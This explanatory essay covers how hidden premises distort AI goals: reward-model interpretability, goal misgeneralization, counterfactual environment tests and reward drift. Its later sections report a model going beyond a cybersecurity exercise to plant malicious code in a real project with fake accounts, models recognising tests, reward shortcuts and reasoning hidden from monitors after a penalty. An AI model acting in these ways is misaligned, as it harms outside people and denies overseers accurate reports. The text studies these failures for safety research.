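To train a probe, somebody has to think of the fact first. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this requirement. A network represents far more concepts than a layer has numbers, so each number plays a part in many concepts and means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the whole list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are its features. In the version that recent work on reward models uses, the calculation is

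z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the list of activations and z gives the strength of each feature. TopK keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. W and D are tables of learned numbers, and b is a learned offset. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. A person, or more often another language model, then reads the passages that activate a feature and proposes a name for it.

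Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built this into a reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. Their model, SARM, calculates its score as

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

so anyone can see how much each feature added or subtracted. A feature that GPT-4o named "Calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080, and "Harmful actions and advice" has −0.00088. This transparency didn't make the scores worse. SARM's 4-billion-parameter version got 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, slightly more than GPT-4.1 (72.3) and a conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters (72.2).

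The researchers also changed the weight of one safety feature. Scores rose for safe replies to safety-related requests and hardly changed for other replies. This is a weaker test than swapping the year, because changing a feature's weight must change the score wherever the feature is active and nowhere else. The test confirms that the feature is active mainly in safe replies, but it doesn't show that safety activates it.

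The feature names may be unreliable. One of three sample passages for the feature "Ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A name like "Polite closing lines" would fit that passage better.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to reward models trained on about 102,000 pairs of replies, most of them chosen to teach safety. For each of 16,384 features, the researchers compared its activity in the replies that judges preferred and those they rejected. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety and gave 32 the top rating. GPT-4o and human raters gave identical ratings to more than 80% of a separate sample of 500 features.

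The researchers then used the 32 features to pick out the training pairs that contributed most and least to learning safety. Removing the lowest 4% raised a 1-billion-parameter model's safety score from 92.30 to 94.20. Reversing the judges' choice in the highest 5% lowered the score to 71.76, whereas reversing a random 5% gave 92.84. So the features, as a group, track what the reward model learned about safety.

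Individual features can still be hard to interpret. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, yet the feature was more active in the replies judges preferred. It may respond to refusals that mention the harm, in which case the description identifies the topic but mistakes the replies' attitude toward it. An engineer who trusted the description would think the reward model rewards harmful content.

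### Scoring every possible word

Researchers can also find a reward model's preferences without examining its activations. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

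Two reward models from the same developer scored words differently. One put "LOVE" near the top and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The other scored "freedom" highly and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Some models also gave very low scores to words for gay people, Black people and Jews, possibly because such words appear often in the unsafe replies that judges reject. Some traits seemed to come from the language model that each reward model was built on. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this held in two of the ten models for "the best thing ever" and in eight for "the worst thing ever".

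A company that replaces its reward model with another of similar benchmark rank assumes that the two are interchangeable. The disagreement between models suggests that they often aren't, but a one-word answer can't show which assumptions about couriers or refunds are built into a model.

### Testing an explanation in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works with longer replies. A language model compares two replies that a reward model has scored and proposes an explanation for the difference in scores, such as "it sounds more confident". A second language model adds that quality to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers then trained the first language model to prefer explanations that pass.

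After training, the best explainer's proposals for one reward model passed in both directions 48.44% of the time, compared with 35.57% for GPT-4o. The same explanations predicted which reply the reward model preferred with 91.56% accuracy. An explanation can therefore identify the preferred reply and still be wrong about why the model preferred it, so even a fluent explanation needs to be tested with an intervention.

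From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six habits that might let an AI system earn reward without doing better work:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using polished, expert-sounding language
- restating what the user said
- adding related topics nobody asked about
- using forceful wording
- quoting precise-looking levels of uncertainty

Retraining the model on examples where the worse reply had one of these habits raised its score on a test of resistance to such tricks from 70.22 to 78.70. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.22, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations. On a separate test of bias, the ordinary data raised the score only from 69.04 to 70.10, while the targeted examples raised it to 74.54.

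### Facts about the world, or only style

The studies of reward models have produced more features than the studies of dates, but hardly anything about the world.

| Study | What it located or identified | Is it a fact about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| van Adrichem and colleagues | The year a model's grammar implies | Yes |
| Niwa and colleagues | How a stated year selects a fact | Yes, but the prompt supplies the year |
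| Elbadry and colleagues | A sign that a stored fact has changed | Partly, since the sign may mean something else |
| Zhang and colleagues | Topics and tone that affect a score | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Content related to safety | No |
| Christian and colleagues | Favoured words and bias against groups | No |
| He and colleagues | Habits of style and presentation | No |

A preference for a style can still depend on a fact. Judges may have liked stated confidence levels because careful replies happened to include them, which is also why the shop's judges liked order numbers. *RewardExplainer* can find the preference, but a person still has to work out which fact once justified it. Judges' beliefs about what they couldn't see also shape a learned reward, but none of these studies looked for those beliefs.

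### Must a capable agent have a model of the world?

Theory suggests that capable agents contain more facts about the world than researchers have found so far. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs well across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Such a model describes which things affect which others, and how strongly.

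The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a parcel has arrived. A tester tells it that somebody is holding back a random share q of all parcels, and raises q until the agent changes its guess from "arrived" to "not arrived". If p is the share that would normally have arrived, an agent that guesses as well as possible switches when

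(1 − q) × p = 0.5

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.8. The agent never stated this figure, but its choices depend on it. Repeating the procedure with mixtures of many changes shows how all the relevant variables are connected. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

The theorem assumes that the tester knows what the agent is trying to maximise and the agent knows which change has occurred. It holds for "almost all" environments, except finely balanced ones where a variable never affects the average result. It also requires that the agent's decision doesn't influence the part of the environment that determines its reward. Guessing about a parcel meets this condition, but answering a complaint doesn't, since the answer affects whether the customer reopens the ticket. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal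 World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions like the complaint reply.

A more important limit for hidden premises is that the theorem covers only variables that affect the reward. The refund agent's reward has no term for money, so the theorem gives no reason to think the agent has learned how much false claims cost the shop. If a designer leaves something out of the objective, the agent's model may lack it too.

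*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act over many steps. The agent can pursue many different goals, including sequences of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. To recover the agent's model of the world, a tester gives it goals that can be met in either of two incompatible ways and sees which one it tries. In a simplified version, the agent has to send reminders to 20 customers and can aim for either "at most k replies" or "more than k replies". If it changes its choice when k is about 14, it expects roughly 70% of customers to reply.

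If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, the recovered estimate differs from it by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent that handles goals with 101 steps at 90% of the best success rate must therefore have learned the probability of an event that happens 10% of the time to within about 4.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error can be about 4.7 in 1,000, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. The agent has the least need to learn premises about rare events, such as a payment tool occasionally reading euros as cents.

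The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even the best such agent's choices reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities. They also assume that the environment is finite, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. Finally, they assume that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes these last two assumptions. The assumption of fixed probabilities is a bigger problem for finding hidden premises, because those premises cause harm when the world changes.

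In these results, an agent also "contains" information only in the narrow sense that a tester can recover it from the agent's choices. The tester doesn't examine the network itself, so the theorems don't show where the information is or whether any single feature carries it. If engineers could recover the refund agent's estimate of how often dissatisfied customers reopen tickets this way, they could compare it with the shop's records. But the agent would have to pursue arbitrary goals competently, and an agent trained only to close tickets might not.

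### Premises with no feature to find

The experiment on the year succeeded because the researchers already suspected that the year mattered and could write thousands of sentences that differed only in the year. Engineers who have never thought of pickup points can't write pairs of orders that differ in that respect.

A sparse autoencoder might reveal a premise that researchers hadn't thought to look for, but only if the network represents it. If every parcel in an agent's training went to somebody's door, "the courier recorded a delivery" and "the customer has the parcel" were always true together. Nothing in training required the agent to represent them separately, so no dictionary of its features would include the difference. A large language model has learned what pickup points are from its training text, but it may never connect them with the refund period.

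Other premises may not be in the network at all. The shop's original rule, 30 days from purchase, depended on quick deliveries, but an agent can apply it by subtracting dates, without any expectation about delivery times. Even a complete map of that agent's features wouldn't include the premise that deliveries are quick.

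## Changing a fact in the environment to see whether behaviour depends on it

A system can depend on a fact that nothing in its network represents, and its behaviour can still reveal this. Suppose the shop's engineers suspect that the refund agent relies on customers receiving their parcels on the recorded delivery date. They can run the agent in one test environment where this is true and another where it is false. Someone has to suspect the premise before running such a counterfactual environment test, but the test doesn't require the agent to report its premises honestly or anyone to find them in its activations.

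### Running the test

For the delivery date, the engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what makes the premise false. In the second environment, the courier leaves each parcel at a pickup point and the customer collects it 12 days later.
2. Change that fact and whatever follows from it, but nothing else. The tracking page and the customer's messages should mention the pickup point, because an environment that contradicts itself mostly tests how the agent handles contradictions.
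3. Write down what would serve the intended goal in each environment. The simulated customer knows when she collected her parcel, so this needn't depend on the courier's date.
4. Run the same claims through both environments many times, since a language model can answer the same message differently on each run.
5. Compare what the agent did, and then compare how well it served the goal.

Comparing the agent's behaviour in the two environments can take hundreds of runs. If the agent mishandles 5% of claims in one and 15% in the other, the engineers need about 140 runs in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even 100 runs without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate of 3%.

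The two comparisons in the last step give four possible outcomes.

| Behaviour after the change | Goal still served | Goal no longer served |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Customers write from a new app, and the agent handles their claims as before | A customer claims 35 days after the recorded delivery but 23 days after she collected the parcel, and the agent refuses |
| Changed | The agent asks when she collected the parcel, then pays | The reopen button has gone, and the agent closes every ticket with an apology |

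The refusal on day 35 is the easiest failure to miss. It is correct if the parcel arrived on the recorded date and wrong if the customer waited 12 days for it. An engineer who compared only the agent's actions would see the same refusal in both cases and wrongly conclude that the delivery premise didn't matter.

Unchanged behaviour that still serves the goal doesn't prove that a premise is irrelevant either, because another fact may have taken its place, as when a complaint form serves the same purpose as the reopen button. An agent that adapts successfully also needs some source of information about the fact. If the courier's page stopped mentioning pickup points, the agent might stop asking about them.

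A test of a finished agent also covers only the behaviour it has already learned. The refund agent could keep serving customers carefully after the reopen button disappears, so the test would not reveal a problem with its reward. To test a premise in the reward, the engineers have to train one agent in each environment and compare them. They may be able to do this only with a small model and a simplified shop.

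### Six worlds instead of 1,024

Premises can also fail together. Ten premises that are each either true or false give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible worlds, and at 140 runs per world a full test would take 143,360 runs. Software testers face the same problem with combinations of settings, and often require only that every *pair* of settings appears in all four combinations. A set of tests that achieves this is a covering array. For ten premises, labelled A to J, six worlds are enough:

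| World | False premises |
|---|---|
| 1 | None (the design world) |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Every premise is true in world 1 and false in three of the last five worlds, and no two premises are false in the same three. Any two premises are both false in at least one world, because two groups of three drawn from five must overlap. Since the two groups differ, each premise is also false in some world where the other is true.

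There are exactly ten ways to choose three worlds from five, so an eleventh premise doesn't fit, and no other arrangement would make room for it. In 1973 Gyula Katona, and independently Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer, worked out how many two-valued settings a given number of tests can cover. Five tests can cover every combination of values for each pair of settings when there are at most four settings, six tests when there are at most ten, and seven when there are at most 15.

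Pairwise testing can miss any failure that needs three or more conditions at once. Let A be "the payment tool reads amounts in cents", B "a clerk approves every payment" and J "the tool rejects refunds larger than the order". The shop refunds €4,000 for a €40 lamp only if all three are false. No world in the table makes them all false, so the agent would pass all six tests. Ten premises have 960 three-way combinations of values, and these six worlds cover 660 of them.

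How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a real failure. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied faults in ordinary software and found that one or two conditions triggered most of them, though a few took as many as six. The same proportions may not hold for AI agents, which respond to everything in their context rather than to a short list of settings.

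A failure in one of these worlds is also hard to diagnose, because worlds 2 to 6 each have six false premises and one failure can hide another. If the tool rejects every call, the agent never gets far enough to pay the wrong amount. To find the cause, the engineers can restore the premises one at a time until the failure disappears. Or they can start with the design world and ten worlds that each change one fact. These 11 tests identify causes directly but include no combinations of false premises. Some combinations will be impossible, such as a shop that uses no courier but has a courier that loses parcels, and the engineers have to replace these combinations without losing pairs that they need.

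### The coin at the end of the level

Machine-learning researchers ran the first well-known tests of this kind on game-playing agents, where changing a fact can be as simple as moving an object. In CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game, the agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin that is normally at the right end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated an earlier experiment that put the coin elsewhere. An agent trained on ordinary levels still crossed the obstacles and reached the right end, but it typically ignored a coin in the middle.

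*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the earlier experiment, which also used a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to collect the keys in the on-screen inventory, which it could never reach.

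In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The agents had come to rely on the coin being at the end of the level and on keys being scarce, both of which were true in training.

In these games the written reward was still right after the change. The best policy for CoinRun's reward is to get the coin wherever it is, so the assumption about the coin's position is in what the agent learned, not in the reward. Engineers can tell whether an assumption is in the learned behaviour or the reward by recording the reward in the changed environment. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly. The refund agent still scores well after the reopen button disappears, even as more customers go without help, which shows that the reward itself is at fault.

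A small change to training fixed the problem in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues found that when training coins appeared anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to find coins throughout the level. Training had to break the link between the coin and the wall, but it didn't have to include every possible coin position.

### Goals that training can't tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains in general terms why this happens. It defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training condition (Definition 7). If every coin in training is at the right-hand wall, the environment is ambiguous between "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall".

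Lemma 1 assumes that training could produce any agent that performs optimally in the training conditions, that these conditions do not distinguish the designer's goal from a second one, and that pursuing the second goal in some other conditions would serve the designer's goal badly. Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that pursues the second goal in those other conditions. The earlier theorems about honest answers apply this idea to a model that gives either its own best estimate or the evaluator's.

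Like Theorem 5.2, the lemma shows only that the wrong outcome is possible. It wouldn't apply to a method that reliably favours the right rule, but training in CoinRun favoured the wrong rule.

Definition 7 suggests that the engineers need to test in an environment where the two goals recommend different actions. More runs in the training conditions can't distinguish the goals. The engineers can list some wrong goals that would have earned full marks in training, such as "refuse anything after day 30", and for each one change a fact in the environment so that following the goal would be a mistake.

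### Why watching the agent isn't enough

Engineers might be able to do without the second environment by studying the agent closely in the first and predicting what it would do in the other. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much can be predicted this way. They assumed an agent that maximises its expected result and knows exactly what each of its actions leads to in the training environment.

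Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Among those patients, the second treatment works every time and the first works half the time. After training, the AI will treat patients who all take another drug that puts their blood pressure at that level. It seems obvious that the AI will choose the second treatment.

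But the training data contain nothing about how the other 60% of patients would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. The 40% give the second treatment a lead of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The other 60% could raise or lower that lead by up to 0.6, so it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the patients that fit the training data perfectly. Under the drug, the second treatment wins by 80% to 20% in one model and loses by 40% to 80% in the other. An observer can't tell which model matches the AI's beliefs, and so can't rule out either choice.

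The prediction is safe if the new condition was common enough in training. With the same success rates, the second treatment would be certain to win if more than two thirds of training patients already had that blood pressure, because the remaining third couldn't cancel its lead. So records from a shop where 2% of parcels go to pickup points will rarely be enough to predict how the refund agent would act if all of them did.

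Bellot and colleagues also proved that evidence from several environments narrows the range, provided the agent knows how its actions turn out in each. But if the agent learns that a mechanism has changed without learning how, its earlier behaviour rules out nothing. An engineer who asks what the agent will do "when deliveries change" therefore has to specify the change before past behaviour can help answer the question.

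These results assume that the agent pursues the quantity the observers measured. If it has learned a related goal instead, the bounds widen, and if nobody knows how the two goals are related, the bounds disappear. A direct test avoids extrapolation, but its result applies only to the environment the engineers built.

### Training on the worlds that separate goals

Training an agent in environments that reveal its false premise can also help remove that premise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary to search for levels where an agent's score is furthest below the best possible score, and they studied how common these levels need to be in training.

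Their first theorem concerns ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, with scores from 0 to 1. A share α of the levels distinguishes the intended goal from a wrong one, and training stops when the agent is within ε of the best average score. If α is no larger than ε, training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal on every level, because failing completely on the distinguishing levels lowers its average score by at most α. If 1% of the refund agent's practice tickets involve pickup points and the engineers accept any agent within 2% of the best score, the agent may never learn to ask about pickup points.

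The second theorem concerns an adversary that picks the levels. If an agent's worst-case shortfall is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average score on any mix of the same levels is at most ε below the best possible. A policy that fails on rare levels can no longer do well, because the adversary can pick those levels every time.

The researchers then trained simulated mice in mazes and varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In one task, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, most levels had more chests than keys, much like the earlier maze. When levels were drawn at random, the mice pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks and about 1% in the dish task.

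In the corner task, every adversarial method worked at a share of 1%. The most flexible one edits difficult levels to make similar ones. When given the exact best score for each level, it worked in all three tasks at every share above zero. That score is seldom known in real training. When the same method had to estimate it from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than random training on the keys and chests task. High scores are hard to reach by luck where chests are scarce, so the method underestimated how badly the agent was doing and concentrated on the wrong levels.

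Without separating levels, the adversary could succeed only if its edits could create some. The same limit applies to He and Dragan's method for choosing test worlds.

A related idea is to grade each answer in several altered environments at once. In *EnvLunch*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to work with databases. The model receives a database and the result of a hidden sequence of operations, such as a table of totals, and has to find operations that produce the same result. A reward for matching the result assumes that a matching answer came from the data, but the model can also earn it by printing the numbers it received.

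To close the loophole, the researchers ran each answer in two or three altered copies of the database, which the model never saw. They deleted 30% of the rows from every table with at least 20 rows and, in some tasks, multiplied the measurements by random factors. The reward was

R = (1 + 0.5 × (1 − t/T)) × min(m₁, …, m_K)

Here m₁ to m_K measure how well the answer matches the hidden operations in each of the K copies, t is the number of turns the model took and T is the maximum. Because the formula takes the minimum, a poor match in any one copy makes the reward low. If the original result was a count of 250 orders, a query that counts orders will give the right number in every copy, but one that just prints "250" will be wrong in copies where some orders have been removed.

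On 208 new tasks of this type, the untrained model had an accuracy of 28.1%. Training with the copies raised this to 46.1%, while training without them lowered it to 16.8%, because the model stopped querying the database and wrote fixed numbers into all its answers. After further training on six benchmarks of real data-analysis tasks, models that had first trained on these artificial tasks were over 9% more accurate on average than models that had not.

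The copies protect only against shortcuts they disrupt. They never alter identifiers, for instance, so a query that selected the right customer by number instead of by the property that matters could still return the correct result in every copy. The refund agent's engineers could grade its work in copies of the shop with different currencies and delivery times, but they would again have to think of changing those facts.

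### Replaying an incident with one fact changed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model went beyond the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempted attack did no real-world harm.

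During the exercise, the model described the maintainer as a "persona", which implies that the maintainer was part of the simulation. If its behaviour depended on that false premise, correcting the premise should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction.

When a long task outgrows the model's context, the model receives a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took one such summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether an attack would harm real people and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

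After about four additions, the model's answers changed, and it said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. An explicit section telling it not to attack had a much stronger effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Of the four outcomes, this is unchanged behaviour that doesn't serve the intended goal. It also suggests that the model's behaviour didn't depend on its stated reason. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that an AI ran the project, although a human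 using such an assistant would have the same file.

The researchers' evidence for the motive is indirect, since it comes largely from what the model wrote. They have stronger evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions, which wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of the mismatch depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a mismatch in three models.

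An engineer who had asked Mythos 5 about its premises would have got correct answers and expected correct behaviour. Likewise, the refund agent may answer correctly when asked whether a customer collected her parcel late, but this doesn't show whether it considers that fact when deciding on her refund.

### When a model recognises the test

All these experiments take place in artificial environments, and current language models often suspect this, which can distort the results in either direction. A model may look worse than it is because it thinks nothing is real and does things it would avoid in real use. It may also behave unusually well if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct.

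Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both effects in a larger test with 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. In each, the model had a permitted target and an opportunity to attack an outsider. They also searched the models' written reasoning for statements that the results of the models' actions were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that results were fabricated |
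|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Disbelief in the scenario can't fully explain the attacks, because the model that attacked most often rarely expressed it. But disbelief is a serious problem with GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers left out of the incident replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

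The good results are also uncertain. The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they considered the possibility of an alignment test much more often, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. The researchers say they can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising what the test is for.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to find signs of unwritten suspicion in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts from an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Suppose a model suspected a test in 29% of runs and behaved perfectly in all of them. An overall failure rate of 5% would then mean a failure rate of about 7% in the other 71%. If it suspected a test in 95% of runs, an overall failure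 rate of 0.3% would mean a failure rate of 6% in the rest.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is less likely to distort a comparison between two environments than a single test, provided that both environments look equally artificial. The suspicion then affects behaviour in both, so any difference must still come from the changed fact. But the change itself can arouse suspicion. A model might suspect a test, for example, if every parcel from a shop arrives 12 days late. A model that disbelieves everything could also ignore the changed fact, and the engineers would then see no difference even though its behaviour would differ in real use. Measuring how often the model suspects a test in each environment would at least show whether the change arouses suspicion.

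Test designers can also make their environments more convincing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly and colleagues built test runs that none of the models they tried could reliably distinguish from records of real deployment. AISI's trouble with GPT-6 Astra later that year suggests that test designers have to repeat this check for each new model.

Järviniemi and colleagues instead reply that bad behaviour should count as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Some models also state during real use that they are in a simulation, and they can be wrong. Anthropic describes four earlier incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The premise that none of this is real can therefore be false too, and a system that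 behaves well only when it rejects that premise isn't safe to deploy. Good behaviour, however, remains weak evidence when the model has recognised the test.

The shop's real past tickets would probably make the most convincing environment for the refund agent. The engineers could change one fact in each ticket and replay it with a payment tool that records refunds instead of paying them. Nearly everything the agent reads would then be genuine. But if the agent asks a question that the original customer never answered, someone has to invent the reply.

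## How a goal goes wrong as the facts behind it change

In a test environment, engineers change one fact when they choose to, but in deployment the change may take years and nobody announces it. A premise can become false in at least four ways, and the way it happens also affects which repairs will work.

| How the premise fails | Example from the shop | What makes it hard to repair |
|---|---|---|
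| The fact changes on its own | Each year, fewer dissatisfied customers reopen their tickets | The change is slow, and scores may improve in the meantime |
| The measure and the goal come apart | Satisfied customers reopen tickets by replying "thanks" | The number of reopened tickets may look normal |
| The system's own optimisation makes it false | Customers learn that complaining to the agent is useless | The next version of the premise comes under the same pressure |
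| A term in the goal stops referring to anything clear | An AI assistant buys a sofa for a family, and the rules mention only "the customer" | The designer may never have had a view |

### Five years of improving scores

The earlier arithmetic for the refund agent treated the loss of reopened tickets as a single event, the redesign of the website. Suppose instead that the website stays the same and customers slowly lose the habit. At launch, everyone with an unsolved problem reopens the ticket, and the share who do so then falls by 10% a year. After t years it is q = 0.9ᵗ, and the average rewards are:

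- **Careful service:** 0.70 − 0.05 × 0.9ᵗ
- **Brushing off:** 0.90 − 0.40 × 0.9ᵗ

| Year | Share who still reopen | Careful service | Brushing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.650 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.660 | 0.576 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.667 | 0.638 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.670 | 0.664 |
| 6 | 53% | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| 8 | 43% | 0.678 | 0.728 |

The best policy changes when q falls to about 0.57, which takes ln 0.57 / ln 0.9, or about 5.3 years. Until then, careful service remains the best policy, and its measured reward rises from 0.65 to about 0.67 only because more customers give up. A manager watching the dashboard would see five years of slow progress, even though 5% of customers still leave with an unsolved problem and the service hasn't improved.

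If the engineers retrain the agent once a year, it will switch policies in year six. The score then rises from 0.670 to 0.687, about four times the usual yearly gain, while the share of customers with unsolved problems rises from 5% to 40%. The score still goes up because the agent saves four messages per ticket. If the dashboard showed the parts of the reward separately, the manager would see reopened tickets jump from 3% to 21%. That would reveal the switch, but over the previous five years the figure would have fallen steadily from 5% to 3%, which would look like an improvement.

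If the decline is 5% a year, the flip comes after about 11 years. At 20% a year, it comes after two and a half. Other facts change suddenly. An update to a model can break an unwritten requirement, and a new release of a tool can change a default.

### Customers who say thanks

During that decline, a reopened ticket always meant an unsolved problem, but that can change too. Suppose the shop's software reopens a ticket whenever the customer replies, and somebody adds a line to the closing email inviting replies. All the dissatisfied customers still reopen their tickets, but now some satisfied ones do too, by writing "thanks".

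Let r be the share of customers who do this after careful service has solved their problem, and assume that nobody thanks an agent that brushed them off. Careful service then earns 0.65 − 0.95r, and brushing customers off still earns 0.50. Brushing them off becomes the best policy once r passes about 0.16. At r = 0.2 the careful agent's score drops to 0.46, and the engineers will probably suspect a fault in the agent. If they retrain it, the score recovers to 0.50 because the agent has learned to brush people off.

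The two changes can also combine. After three years of the slow decline, careful service leads by only 0.055, and it falls behind if 6% of satisfied customers send thank-you messages.

The distinction matters in practice, even though one could call this just another fact changing on its own, since somebody edited an email. A yearly survey of dissatisfied customers would show that they had stopped reopening tickets, but it would miss the thank-you messages.

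Checking the correlation between "the ticket stayed closed" and "the problem was solved" provides limited reassurance, because it covers only tickets handled under the current policy. At the 5.3-year point, with no thank-you messages, the correlation is still about 0.75 among tickets that the careful agent handles. But which policy is best also depends on what would happen under the other policies.

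### A penalty on written reasoning

Customers' habits and the wording of an email can change regardless of what the agent does. Training itself can also make a premise false, as in a clear case Google reported in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, which are ways of earning reward without doing the task properly. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Penalizing the reasoning can reduce shortcuts only if the reasoning matches what the model does.

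This was mostly true at the start, when the model mentioned nearly nine out of ten of its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that terms related to shortcuts then became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

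If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the vocabulary of the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

Google has some evidence against the alternative explanation that models mention shortcuts less as training goes on, with or without a penalty. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. But the run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Cheng also notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what their reasoning shows, so the same mistake might have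 a smaller effect on a model with less control.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as a reason why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. When reopened tickets slowly decline, the engineers can measure q again and adjust the charge per message. Giving the reasoning penalty a better list of suspicious words would be the wrong fix, because training would push the model to avoid those words as well.

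### Preferences that a system can change

A system can also change people's preferences, but most alignment methods treat them as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what follows if they aren't. It adds a variable θ to the usual Markov decision process to represent the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both θ and the rest of the world, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The same event can therefore have several scores, and somebody has to decide which score to use.

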